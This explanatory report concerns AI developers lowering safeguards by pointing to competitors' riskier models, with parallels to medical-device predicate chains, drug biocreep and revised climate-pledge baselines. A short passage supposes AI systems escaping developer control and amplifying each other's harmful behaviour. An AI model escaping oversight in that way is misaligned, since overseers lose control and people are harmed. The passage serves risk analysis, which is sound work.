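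Even a company's own models are hard to judge. If a company is unsure whether its model is over the threshold, it should be cautious and act as if it is. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, applying stronger protections while still working out whether the model needed them. But when a company is unsure about a competitor's model, it should assume the model is below the threshold, because otherwise it could lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

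Public information about a competitor's model may exaggerate its abilities or come from tests that aren't comparable. Safeguards are even harder to compare, because outsiders can't see some of them. A competitor may have removed dangerous material from the training data, or may keep its monitoring secret so that attackers can't work around it. Two companies can also get equally good protection from quite different methods. Companies have sometimes tested each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and anyone can examine an open-weights model directly. Comparisons are therefore most reliable for open-weights models and least reliable for the closed models of direct competitors.

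All three answers also have to be right. If a company had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Assuming independence may be too generous, because commercial pressure could push all three answers toward weaker safeguards.

### When attackers can switch models

The answer to the question about total risk depends on the danger. For misuse, such as getting help with a biological weapon, attackers can use a competitor's model instead. According to Williams and colleagues, when two models are equally capable, risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together.

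In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers, 30% would succeed with an unprotected model and 10% with a protected one. Sixty of the attackers know about the competitor's unprotected model and can use it, while the other 40 use only the first company's model.

| | Successes if the company keeps its safeguards | Successes if it drops them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who can use the competitor's model | 18 | 18 |
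| 40 who use only the company's model | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 22 | 30 |

Dropping the safeguards adds eight successful attacks, an increase of more than a third, although an equally dangerous model was already available. In general, if N people attempt an attack, a share s of them can switch, and the success rates are r without safeguards and g with them, the number of extra successes is

N(1 − s)(r − g).

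This is zero only if everyone can switch or the safeguards never worked. If all 100 could use the competitor's model, there would be 30 successes either way, and the developers' argument would be right.

Williams and colleagues doubt that every attacker can switch to a more dangerous model. An attacker may not know that one exists and may use the best-known model instead. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but going from a chatbot to an open-weights model can require computers and skills that a novice lacks. So the argument that attackers can switch works better for experts than for novices, who are the focus of many weapons thresholds.

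Williams and colleagues think attackers probably gain something from combining models, because one model may be strong where another is weak. If using two unprotected models together raised the 60 attackers' success rate to 35%, they would succeed 21 times instead of 18. In that case, dropping the company's safeguards would raise the total from 22 to 33, an increase of half.

### When each deployment adds its own risk

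Accidents are different because the people at risk are ordinary users, who are not looking for the most dangerous model. Williams and colleagues' examples are chatbots that worsen a user's delusions, assist a suicide attempt or give harmful health advice. A company that lowers its safeguards against these harms puts its own users at risk, whatever its competitors do.

Suppose one user in a million suffers serious accidental harm each year without safeguards, and one in 10 million with them. A company with safeguards and 100 million users would have 10 cases a year, and a competitor with no safeguards and 50 million users would have 50. If the company dropped its safeguards to match, its own cases would rise to 100 and the total would rise from 60 to 150. A clause based on substitution therefore has little justification for accidents, unless the company's safeguards are so inconvenient that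 they drive its users to the competitor.

A system that escapes its developer's control adds risk in a similar way. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second with an independent 1% chance raises the total to almost 2%, and ten such models raise it to about 9.6%. Williams and colleagues warn that the result could be worse than the sum, because escaped systems might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. On the other hand, if two models share a flaw because their developers used the same methods, they may fail together, and the second then adds less risk than an independent model would. Even then, lowering the safeguards on the second model removes a barrier that might have contained it.

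### Ten increases of 10%

Even a company that answers all three questions correctly will often find that its release increases risk slightly. Suppose the rule is that a new model may be at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. Ten releases in a row, each 10% riskier than the last, would all comply:

| Release | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the original model |
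|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| 2nd | 1.1x | 1.21x |
| 5th | 1.1x | 1.6x |
| 8th | 1.1x | 2.1x |
| 10th | 1.1x | 2.6x |

If each release is 10% riskier than the one before it, the tenth is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as risky as the original model, even though no release exceeded the 10% limit. If the companies had compared every release with the original model instead, the second would have broken the rule. If five companies took turns, each would have released two of the ten models and could truthfully report that both complied.

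A limit per release doesn't limit the increase per year. If each release can raise risk by up to 10%, four releases a year can multiply risk by about 1.5, and 12 can multiply it by about 3.1. A company could also stay within the limit by splitting a 21% increase into two releases that each raise risk by 10%. A yearly limit for the whole industry would prevent both problems, but someone would have to divide the allowance among the companies.

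The figure of 2.6 is most relevant to misuse, where attackers can pick the riskiest model. For accidents, the older models add to the risk too. If the original and all ten successors remained in equally wide use, their combined accident risk would be about 18.5 times that of the original alone. That is an extreme case, since most users move to newer models. Developers may also make each release safer than the last, in which case the reductions in risk would compound instead.

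Noticing such a drift requires knowing how much risk was acceptable at the start. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, argue that a stated limit on acceptable risk gives outsiders a reference point for detecting any weakening. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

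### The objection that marginal risk is an excuse

The critics who call marginal risk an excuse also point out that with only about three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the total risk is roughly a third to a tenth. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too. They also consider the approach anti-cooperative, because developers should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and a policy that takes others' recklessness as given makes it seem normal.

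One reply is that dividing the total by the number of developers overstates each one's contribution when the danger is large, because if one developer causes a catastrophe, the next developer's failure no longer matters. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so.

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
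|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds only 2.9 points, far less than a third of the total. The arithmetic is right, but it supports the critics' broader point. Each of the three could truthfully argue that its withdrawal would lower the risk by less than 3 points, even though the withdrawal of all three would lower it by 89. An assessment that considers one company at a time, with the others' plans held fixed, leaves out that 89-point reduction. The overlap almost disappears when the risks are small. If each developer independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would still add 0.98 points.

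Another reply is that developers build AI because they think their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome, not because their marginal risk is small. That may well be their motive, but it doesn't answer the objection to the clauses, which is about what a company's written policy allows it to do.

Comparisons with other industries give mixed support for tying safeguards to what competitors do. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. But they note that people in biosecurity do sometimes reason from marginal risk. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. Those laboratories are under strict outside supervision, so an outsider can check the claim and track the total risk, whereas AI developers mostly make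 the comparison themselves.

### Reference models in the EU's code of practice

Williams and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act leaves unclear whether a company may assess its risk relative to competitors. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance with the Act, appears to permit this for security when the comparison is with open models, where substitution is most plausible. Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether a company may use competitors as a reference for safety measures, such as those that stop a model from helping with an attack.

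The code also calls a model "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well with a reference model. A competitor clause lets a company cite a more dangerous model to justify weaker safeguards, but a company making this claim has to cite a safe one, so a rival's reckless release doesn't help. The company also needs to know the reference model well, which is much easier with its own earlier models than with a competitor's closed one. But "similarly" allows small differences. If each new model became the reference for the next, those differences could add up, as they can in chains of medical-device approvals, unless every model also had to match the first.

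## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

Since 1976, US law has let manufacturers sell many medical devices based on a comparison with a device already on the market. The earlier device may have reached the market the same way, so a new device can be the latest in a chain of comparisons that goes back decades. A similar chain forms when AI developers compare each model with the last one released, but the results are much better documented for medical devices.

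Before 1976, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally did not review medical devices before they went on sale. The Medical Device Amendments of that year created three risk classes for devices. Congress intended the riskiest, Class III, to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical trial data. It also created a less demanding route, called 510(k). A manufacturer using this route must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Best Practices for Selecting Predicate Devices*, and must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. Congress meant 510(k) as a temporary measure while the FDA classified devices already in use, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA commissioned.

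If a new device differs technologically from its predicate, the FDA considers whether the difference makes the device less safe or effective, or raises new questions about either. Since 1990 the agency has been able to require clinical studies to help it decide. The Institute of Medicine found that the FDA generally cleared devices without evidence of safety or effectiveness. About 15% of the Class II and Class III submissions that the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and it found 99.5% of those devices equivalent to their predicates. That rate may be high partly because of which devices manufacturers chose to submit.

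Clearance means only that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate. All predicates descend from devices sold before 1976, and nobody systematically assessed those devices individually. Expert panels considered the risks of each type of device to classify it, but they did not check whether a particular heart valve or hip implant worked.

Differences can also interact along the chain. Suppose device B copies A in a new material, and device C copies B with a larger moving part. B's maker has to justify the new material, and C's maker has to justify the larger part. The larger part might have been harmless in the old material but wear badly in the new one. Comparing C with B might not reveal this if B hasn't been used in patients for long, and nobody has to compare C with A.

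### The ancestry of the ASR XL hip

The ASR XL, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved against a metal cup. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route in 2008. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 different devices.

The chain ended at three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, so it spanned at least 32 years. *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the researchers' finding that manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008. Patients with these hips had needed surgery to repair or replace the implant (revision) far more often than patients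 with other hips.

The ASR XL's clearance therefore had two problems, drift and a poor standard for comparison. Even if every device in the chain had performed as well as its predecessor, the ASR XL would only have been as good as three hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often. A direct comparison with the McKee-Farrar would have prevented drift but still used a poor hip as the standard.

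The drift came from what Ardaugh and colleagues call a split predicate. DePuy matched the hip's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball to earlier devices, none of which had combined all three features. The clearance did not rest on a clinical trial of the combination, and the researchers concluded that nobody had shown the hip to be safe and effective.

Evidence of failure came from registries, which record hip operations and any later revisions. The ASR hips went on sale in 2004, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*. By 2007, the Australian registry had reported high revision rates for the ASR, according to a timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*. The US cleared the XL a year later, although the ASR name also covered a related design that resurfaced the patient's own joint. Ardaugh and colleagues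 compared the ASR with all other conventional total hips in the Australian registry and found that its revision rate was evidently higher after nine months and then grew much worse. They thought a clinical trial might have caught the problem.

The registry also supplied a better reference than the 510(k) review, because it compared the ASR with the hips that patients would otherwise have received rather than with predicates the manufacturer had chosen.

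DePuy voluntarily recalled the ASR system in August 2010 (*Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD*), and the UK regulator issued an alert the next month. In a group of Chinese patients at one centre, surgeons had to revise 18 of 74 ASR hips, or 24%, over an average of about seven years (Jin, Ran and colleagues, *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System*, 2019). With so few patients, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 16% to 35%, and the rate may differ at other centres. In May 2011, the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study their products in patients who already had them (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012).

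A device can still serve as a predicate after a voluntary recall. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the law required his staff to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market. A dangerous device could therefore remain available as a predicate because its manufacturer had withdrawn it promptly instead of waiting for the FDA to act. RAPS reported that a 2012 law gave the FDA some ability to close this loophole, though less directly than campaigners had wanted.

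Metal-on-metal hips also used a route not meant for their class. They were Class III devices, but Congress had temporarily let some Class III devices that predated the 1976 law, and their successors, use the 510(k) route. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for ending this exception, but the agency had still not finished by December 2012.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict and the defence

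In 2011 the Institute of Medicine concluded that, with some exceptions, the 510(k) process was not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and could not be made to do so as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. It recommended that Congress replace the process for moderate-risk (Class II) devices once the FDA had gathered enough information to design a successor. It thought the performance of similar devices might still form part of the evidence under a new system.

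Supporters of the 510(k) route pointed to the small number of Class I recalls, the most serious kind, among devices it had cleared. The committee agreed that there was no public-health crisis and that long clinical use gave some confidence in the older devices. But it found that recall figures were a poor measure of safety, and that data collected after devices went on sale were too limited to show how much harm the devices caused. A low number of recalls could mean that few devices fail or that few failures are detected. The problems with the ASR hip implant were discovered partly because Australia tracked the outcomes of hip replacements.

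The other defence was that the route promoted innovation, which was one of the FDA's stated aims for it. A manufacturer can bring out an improved device sooner if it doesn't have to run a trial for every change. This is a serious argument for small changes, because patients are worse off when a better device is delayed. The committee could not tell whether the route had helped or hindered innovation, because nobody had collected the necessary information. It defined innovation as change that improves health care, and thought quick access to the market was a poor measure of it.

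Shuren maintained that the FDA had to follow the law on weak predicates, but he had called for Congress to close the loophole.

### The FDA's advice on choosing a predicate

In September 2023 the agency proposed a partial remedy. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) recommends that manufacturers choose a predicate that

- the FDA cleared using well-established methods;
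- meets or exceeds expected safety and performance;
- has no unresolved safety problems arising from its design or use;
- has not been the subject of a recall related to its design.

The second recommendation could lead to gradual improvement instead of drift. If manufacturers compare new devices only with good recent ones, the standard rises as devices get better. The fourth would steer manufacturers away from using the ASR XL as a comparison, because it covers all recalls, including those the FDA did not order.

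The advice would do less about a weak ancestor, because it concerns the predicate that a manufacturer selects. A recent hip implant with a clean record could satisfy it even if the implant's chain of predicates went back to the McKee-Farrar. The FDA also says in the draft that the advice is non-binding and that manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. Even so, BioWorld, a trade publication, expected that the industry might see it as an attempt to limit the devices manufacturers could cite.

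Three years later, the document was still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places it, along with guidance on clinical data and on implants, on an "Under Construction" list of documents that the agency develops only as resources permit. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's running record of device news, included no final version up to 24 September 2026. The agency's top priorities for the following year include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

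### Drugs that may be slightly worse

Drug regulators also accept comparisons with existing products, but they require a trial in patients to show that the new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a set numerical margin. Researchers can run this kind of trial, called a non-inferiority trial, when an effective treatment exists and giving some patients a placebo may be unethical. A slightly less effective drug can still be worth having if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take.

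Suppose an old drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. The new drug passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its shortfall lies below 10 points. With about 250 patients in each group, the interval extends roughly 7 points on either side of the result, so to pass, the new drug can do at most about 3 points worse in the trial. A drug that is truly 10 points worse would pass about one time in 40, and one that is truly 5 points worse about three times in ten.

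Such losses could accumulate if each approved drug became the comparison for the next. Statisticians call this biocreep. In principle, a series of trials could end with a drug no better than a placebo, even though every drug in the series had passed its trial.

To prevent this, regulators start from the old drug's effect over placebo in earlier trials. The FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials uses M1 for the effect that researchers can confidently assume. If earlier trials showed an advantage of 30 points over placebo, with a confidence interval from 20 to 40, M1 might be 20 points. Researchers then choose a smaller margin, M2, which is the most of M1 that patients could acceptably lose. If the new drug must keep at least half of M1, M2 is 10 points.

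How well this works over several generations depends on which drug each new drug is tested against. In the hypothetical case below, drug A beats placebo by at least 20 points, and drugs B, C and D follow. The figures show the minimum advantage over placebo, in points, that a successful trial would still guarantee.

| Drug | Tested against the previous drug, margin always 10 | Tested against the previous drug, margin half its guaranteed advantage | Tested against A, margin always 10 |
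|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| D | −10 | 2.5 | 10 |

With a fixed margin of 10 points, D could be worse than a placebo. Tying the margin to the previous drug's advantage over placebo keeps every drug above placebo, but the guaranteed advantage still halves with each new drug. It stays at 10 points only if each new drug is compared with A or must keep half of A's effect. The shrinking margin in the middle column discourages long chains, because halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. A trial comparing C with B would need about 1,000 patients per group instead of 250.

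The 510(k) route generally has no equivalent of the margin or of M1. A manufacturer doesn't have to state how much worse its device might be than its predicate, and no rule limits how much worse the latest device in a chain can be than the first. A placebo is hardly possible for an artificial hip, but regulators could use the revision rate of established hips as the fixed reference.

Even M1 is reliable only if the old drug still works as well as it did in the placebo trials. A drug's effect can shrink if, for example, bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic or general care improves. If A now beat placebo by only 8 points, a new drug within 10 points of A could be worse than no treatment. The new trial has no placebo group, so its results alone would not show this.

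### How often effectiveness declines

The available evidence suggests that biocreep is uncommon in drug trials. In *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of trials, varying factors such as the quality of the new drugs and the choice of comparison drug. They found biocreep was rare unless the comparison drug's effect changed from one trial to the next.

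In *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, Soonawala and colleagues (2010) examined 170 published trials and found that the new treatments were on average almost exactly as effective as the old ones. The same was true of the treatments that the trials had judged non-inferior. A non-inferiority margin always allows a new treatment to be somewhat less effective than the old one, but most developers evidently did not use this allowance, perhaps because a drug whose true efficacy is near the margin will usually fail the trial.

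Soonawala and colleagues warned that this average may be too favourable, because journals may be less likely to publish disappointing trials. Their study compared each new treatment with its immediate predecessor, so the average could be near zero even if a few lines of treatment steadily got worse while others improved. Finding those lines would require tracing them back, as Ardaugh and colleagues did for the hip.

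## Climate pledges whose reference level was raised after publication

A climate pledge is usually measured against a single reference level, either a country's emissions in a past year or a forecast for a future one. A government can raise that level after making the pledge, which lets it emit more without changing the percentage it promised to cut.

A country that promises to cut emissions by a fraction r from a reference level E may still emit (1 − r)E. Raising E by 10% while keeping r fixed raises the limit by 10%. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country files its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and chooses its own reference level. Article 4.3 of the agreement requires each successive pledge to go further than the last. In December 2020, Brazil and Mexico each filed an update that kept its old percentages but raised the reference level.

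### Brazil's 43% cut from a higher 2005 level

In September 2015, Brazil pledged to cut its emissions to 37% below their 2005 level by 2025, with an "indicative" goal of 43% below by 2030. In an annex, it listed its emissions as 2.1 billion tonnes in 2005, falling to 1.3 billion in 2025 and 1.2 billion in 2030 with these cuts. The figures are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which convert methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. They exclude emissions offset by the carbon that vegetation absorbs.

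The December 2020 update, *Brazil's Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC)*, confirmed the 37% cut and made the 43% cut a formal commitment. It gave no tonnages. For the 2005 level, it referred readers to an emissions inventory that the government had sent to the UN in April 2016, which put the total at 2.8 billion tonnes instead of 2.1 billion.

Observatório do Clima, a Brazilian network of environmental groups, calculated the new emissions limits within days in *NDC and the carbon trick maneuver* (2020). Brazil's limit had risen from 1.3 to 1.76 billion tonnes for 2025, and from 1.2 to about 1.6 billion for 2030. The extra 400 million tonnes in 2030 was nearly as much as Brazil had emitted from all its energy use in 2019. The new 2030 limit was about the same as Brazil's total net emissions in 2019, which the network estimated at 1.57 billion tonnes. Brazil could therefore have met its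 pledge without reducing deforestation from its 2019 level, when it lost 10,129 square kilometres of Amazon forest.

The government presented the update as progress because a 43% cut is six percentage points larger than a 37% cut. But the two cuts apply to different years, and Brazil had already published both in 2015. The update was stricter only in that the 2030 goal was no longer just indicative.

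Brazil's government also called the update a "new first" pledge. La Rovere, Prolo and Borges (2021), in *Scientific and legal analysis of the new Brazilian nationally determined contribution (NDC)*, argue that it chose this label to avoid Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement, which covers only "successive" pledges. They say Brazil could not weaken its pledge under either that article or Article 4.11, which lets a country adjust an existing pledge only to make it more ambitious. They concede that the agreement does not specify how to measure ambition. A government can therefore defend a pledge by citing its unchanged percentage reduction, even if critics object that it allows more tonnes of emissions.

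### Why better data can weaken a pledge

The higher figure for 2005 seems to have come from better science. Most of the uncertainty in Brazil's emissions estimates comes from deforestation. Satellite images show how much forest people have cleared, but not how much carbon it held. Researchers have to estimate the carbon from aerial surveys, some decades old, and from ground measurements that cover only a small part of the country.

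*Evolução dos inventários nacionais de gases de efeito estufa* (Veloso, 2019) compares the inventory behind the 2015 pledge with its successor. For the Amazon, the newer inventory found 51% more deforested area and assumed that primary forest absorbs 31% less carbon, and both changes raise estimated net emissions. Veloso attributes the differences to improved methods. Veloso finished the study a year before the government filed its update, so it was not a response to the dispute.

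Even Observatório do Clima considers such revisions normal and thinks countries should always use their latest inventory, but it objects that Brazil kept the same percentage cuts. Keeping the 2030 limit at 1.2 billion tonnes would have required raising the cut from 43% to 57%, because 1.2 billion is 57% below the revised baseline of 2.8 billion. The 2025 cut would have had to rise from 37% to about 54% to keep that year's limit unchanged.

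That calculation treats two pledges as equivalent if they allow the same number of tonnes. But a new method also changes the estimates for later years. La Rovere and colleagues note that good practice requires researchers to recalculate the whole series so that all years remain comparable. If the old method had missed a quarter of emissions in every year, an unchanged 43% target would have required the same effort as before. In that case, holding Brazil to 1.2 billion tonnes on the new measure would have made the pledge stricter.

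Suppose the revision multiplies the estimate for the base year by b, and the estimate for the same real emissions in the target year by t. The percentage cut that requires the same real emissions as the original cut r is

1 − (1 − r) × t/b.

For Brazil, b is 2.8/2.1, or about 1.33. If t is also 1.33, the equivalent cut is still 43%. If the revision affects only the past, t is 1 and the equivalent cut is 57%. If t is 1.1, the equivalent cut is 53%.

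The true value of t was probably between 1 and 1.33. The revision lowered the estimate of how much carbon primary forest absorbs, which raises net emissions in every year. It also found more deforested area, which mostly affects years with a lot of deforestation, such as 2005. According to La Rovere and colleagues, Brazil's emissions fell by 52% between 2004 and 2012, mainly because deforestation fell sharply. A year in which Brazil met its pledge would probably have relatively little deforestation, so the revision should raise the estimate for that year by less than the estimate for 2005. Leaving the 43% unchanged therefore almost certainly weakened the pledge, though perhaps by less than the full 400 million tonnes.

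A climate pledge with a 2005 baseline depends on an estimate of that year's emissions, which can be revised after the pledge is published. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has the same problem. New evidence about how well novices did with those tools could move its threshold even if the wording stayed the same.

The timing also weakens the government's case. Brazil already had the higher estimate in April 2016, five months before it ratified the Paris Agreement with the lower tonnages still in its pledge. It could have settled then which number took precedence. In January 2021, weeks after filing the update, it sent the UN another inventory, which put 2005 emissions at 2.4 billion tonnes.

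### Lawsuits and corrections in Brazil

The update allowed for recalculation when methods improved, so the lower estimate tightened the pledge. Under the new inventory, a 43% cut meant about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2030. That undid half of the increase without any decision to be more ambitious, though the limit was still higher than in 2015. A percentage pledge tied to the latest data can become looser or stricter when the data are revised.

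In April 2021, six young activists sued the government, asking for the update to be annulled and replaced with a more ambitious one. Climate Litigation Database's *Six Youths v. Minister of Environment and Others* records that a federal court in São Paulo accepted that it could hear the case but refused an injunction, because it could not conclude at that early stage that the pledge fell short of the greatest possible ambition. The government argued that national courts had no authority over its international acts and that the update followed international best practice.

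The parties settled in November 2023. University College Cork's *Six Youths v. Minister of Environmental Affairs* quotes the settlement's main clause, in which the government agreed to set its next target transparently, with broad public participation, and to make its "best efforts" to be more ambitious. The court closed the case in September 2024 without ruling on whether keeping the same percentage target while raising the baseline violates the Paris Agreement.

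Brazil had meanwhile corrected the pledge itself. It raised the 2030 cut to 50% in 2022 and to 53% in 2023, which brought the limit back to where it had been in 2015:

| | 2005 emissions (billion tonnes) | Cut by 2030 | Limit in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of 2015 | 2.1 | 43% | 1.2 |
| Update of December 2020 | 2.8 | 43% | 1.6 |
| Same update, inventory of January 2021 | 2.4 | 43% | 1.4 |
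| Correction of 2023 | about 2.5 | 53% | 1.2 |

The 2023 correction also raised the pledged cut for 2025 from 37% to 48%, which set a limit of 1.32 billion tonnes. Brazil has probably missed it. DDP Initiative's *Brazil* (2025) projected that 2025 emissions would be about 0.4 billion tonnes over the limit and 33% below the 2005 level. Emissions of about 1.7 billion tonnes would have been just within the 1.76 billion that the 2020 update originally allowed, so without the correction and the newer inventories, Brazil could have reported that it met its target.

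Brazil's next pledge is to cut emissions by 59% to 67% from 2005 levels by 2035, which the government equates to emitting between 1.05 and 0.85 billion tonnes. But Política por Inteiro (2025) quotes a caveat that the tonnages may change if the inventory is adjusted, so the percentages still take precedence.

That qualification could also earn Brazil money. Countries can sell other countries any emission reductions beyond their pledges, and Instituto Talanoa (2024) reads the upper limit of 1.05 billion tonnes as the point below which Brazil could start selling. If a future inventory raised the 2005 estimate by 10%, that limit would rise by 105 million tonnes, and Brazil could have up to that much more to sell, depending on how much the new method also raised the estimate of its 2035 emissions.

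Further revisions are likely. Agência Brasil (2026) reports that fires released a record 241 million tonnes in 2024, which Brazil's official inventory does not include. Adding these emissions could double the country's net emissions from land-use change that year. Veloso had recommended including fires not associated with deforestation. If Brazil adds them for every year, the effect on the pledge will depend on how much burned in 2005 compared with the target year. Adding them only to the base year would weaken the pledge.

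### Mexico's higher forecast

Observatório do Clima thought Brazil was probably the only large emitter to have weakened its pledge since the Paris Agreement. Mexico filed its own update three weeks later, on 30 December 2020.

Mexico originally pledged that its emissions in 2030 would be 22% below "business as usual", its forecast of what they would be without any climate policy, or up to 36% below with international support. That forecast was 973 million tonnes. In 2020, the Government of Mexico repeated both percentages and described the part of its pledge on cutting emissions as "strengthened", but it raised the forecast to 991 million tonnes, a figure that ISIpedia's *Short introduction on Mexico's emissions* quotes from the filing.

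| 2030 emissions (million tonnes) | Original forecast | 2020 forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 973 | 991 | 18 |
| Limit with a 22% cut | 759 | 773 | 14 |
| Limit with a 36% cut | 623 | 634 | 12 |

The increase of about 2% was much smaller than Brazil's, and Mexico could have offset it by raising the 22% cut to 23.4%. The decision to leave the percentage unchanged is harder to explain because such a small change would have kept the pledge equivalent.

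The comparison also depends on using the same units. *Pledges and targets* (2020), by Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that rates countries' pledges, gives Mexico's original forecast as 955.7 million tonnes. The group had converted the forecast to an older set of warming values, in which a tonne of methane counts as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 28. Comparing that figure with 991 would suggest that Mexico had raised its forecast by 35 million tonnes, but about half of the difference comes from the conversion.

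Mexico's forecast is a weaker reference than emissions in a past year because it is a counterfactual. It depends on assumptions about economic growth and energy, and a government that wants to emit more under its pledge can choose assumptions that raise the forecast.

A country can also meet a pledged percentage cut from a forecast while its emissions grow. Mexico emitted about 737 million tonnes in 2019, before subtracting what forests absorbed, according to a country profile by LEDS LAC (2023), a Latin American network on low-emission development. The 22% cut would have let emissions grow by about 5% from that level. Brazil similarly pledged in 2009 to emit 36% to 39% less in 2020 than forecast. La Rovere and colleagues describe that forecast as very high, partly because it assumed that gasoline would supply all the additional fuel for light vehicles. The resulting limit was 2.0 to 2.1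 billion tonnes, at least a third more than Brazil emitted in 2015.

Climate Action Tracker concluded in its *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* that Mexico's update made its pledge less ambitious and broke the rule that each pledge must go further than the last. It lowered the target's rating by one category, to "Highly insufficient".

Greenpeace challenged the update in a Mexican court in 2021. Climate Change Laws of the World's *Greenpeace v. Instituto Nacional de Ecología y Cambio Climático and Others* summarises its case, which rested on the human rights law principle that governments may not go backwards. Greenpeace objected to the additional 14 million tonnes and to the loss of the original pledge's goals of peaking emissions in 2026 and halving them by 2050. Losing those goals may well have mattered more than the added tonnes because, for instance, a government without a peak year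 can let emissions rise throughout the 2020s and leave the whole reduction to its successors.

Greenpeace appealed after a judge ruled against it in July 2021. An appeals court then granted a "definitive suspension" of the 2020 pledge, as Energía Debate's *Compromisos climáticos de México deben ser más ambiciosos y progresivos* reports. Despite its name, a definitive suspension under Mexican law lasts only until a court decides the case. Greenpeace warned the government not to use the ruling as an excuse for doing nothing about the climate.

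Climate Action Tracker (2022) regretted that the courts had not ordered Mexico to set new targets. For its own assessment, it went back to the original forecast and recalculated the 2030 emissions limit as 757 million tonnes, or 620 million with international support, excluding forestry. The legal challenge had therefore restored the old reference level, at least for outside assessors, but had not made the pledge more ambitious than it was in 2016.

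Mexico made a larger change in late 2022, raising the main cut to 35% and the conditional one to 40%. According to Enerdata's *Mexico's updated NDC increases its GHG emissions reduction targets*, these cuts amount to 347 and 397 million tonnes from the same forecast of 991 million. The new limits are therefore 644 and 594 million tonnes. Mexico never reversed the increase in its forecast, but the new percentages more than made up for it. Measured from the original forecast of 973 million, the 644 million limit would still be a cut of about 34%.

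The 35% is more conditional than the original 22%, however, because 5 points of it depend on international cooperation and planned finance for clean energy. The remaining 30% cut would allow 694 million tonnes, still well below the original pledge's 759 million.

### Airlines and the missing year

Keeping the agreed baseline for international aviation would have made the sector's commitment much stricter than anyone had expected. In 2016, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, adopted an offsetting scheme called CORSIA. Airlines would pay for emission reductions elsewhere to compensate for growth in the sector's international emissions above a baseline, the average of 2019 and 2020. ICAO used two years to reduce the influence of any one unusual year.

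The pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020. That June, ICAO's governing council decided to use 2019 emissions alone as the baseline for the pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023. In October 2022, ICAO's member states set the baseline for 2024 to 2035 at 85% of 2019 emissions.

Suppose airline emissions were 100 in 2019 and fell to 40 in 2020, but would have grown to 104 without the pandemic. The last two columns show how much airlines would have to offset if emissions later recovered to 90 or grew to 110.

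| Baseline (hypothetical) | Level | Offsets at 90 | Offsets at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020, as expected in 2016 | 102 | 0 | 8 |
| Average of 2019 and 2020, with the pandemic | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| 2019 alone | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 85% of 2019 | 85 | 5 | 25 |

The International Air Transport Association, which represents most of the world's large airlines, argued that an abnormal year was an unfair reference. The example supports much of that argument. Under the original formula, airlines would have to offset emissions long before traffic returned to its old level, and would have to offset five times as much as expected once emissions reached 110. Governments had agreed in 2016 to a scheme for offsetting growth in emissions, not their recovery from a shutdown. Using 2019 alone gives a baseline close to the one governments had in mind, though slightly stricter.

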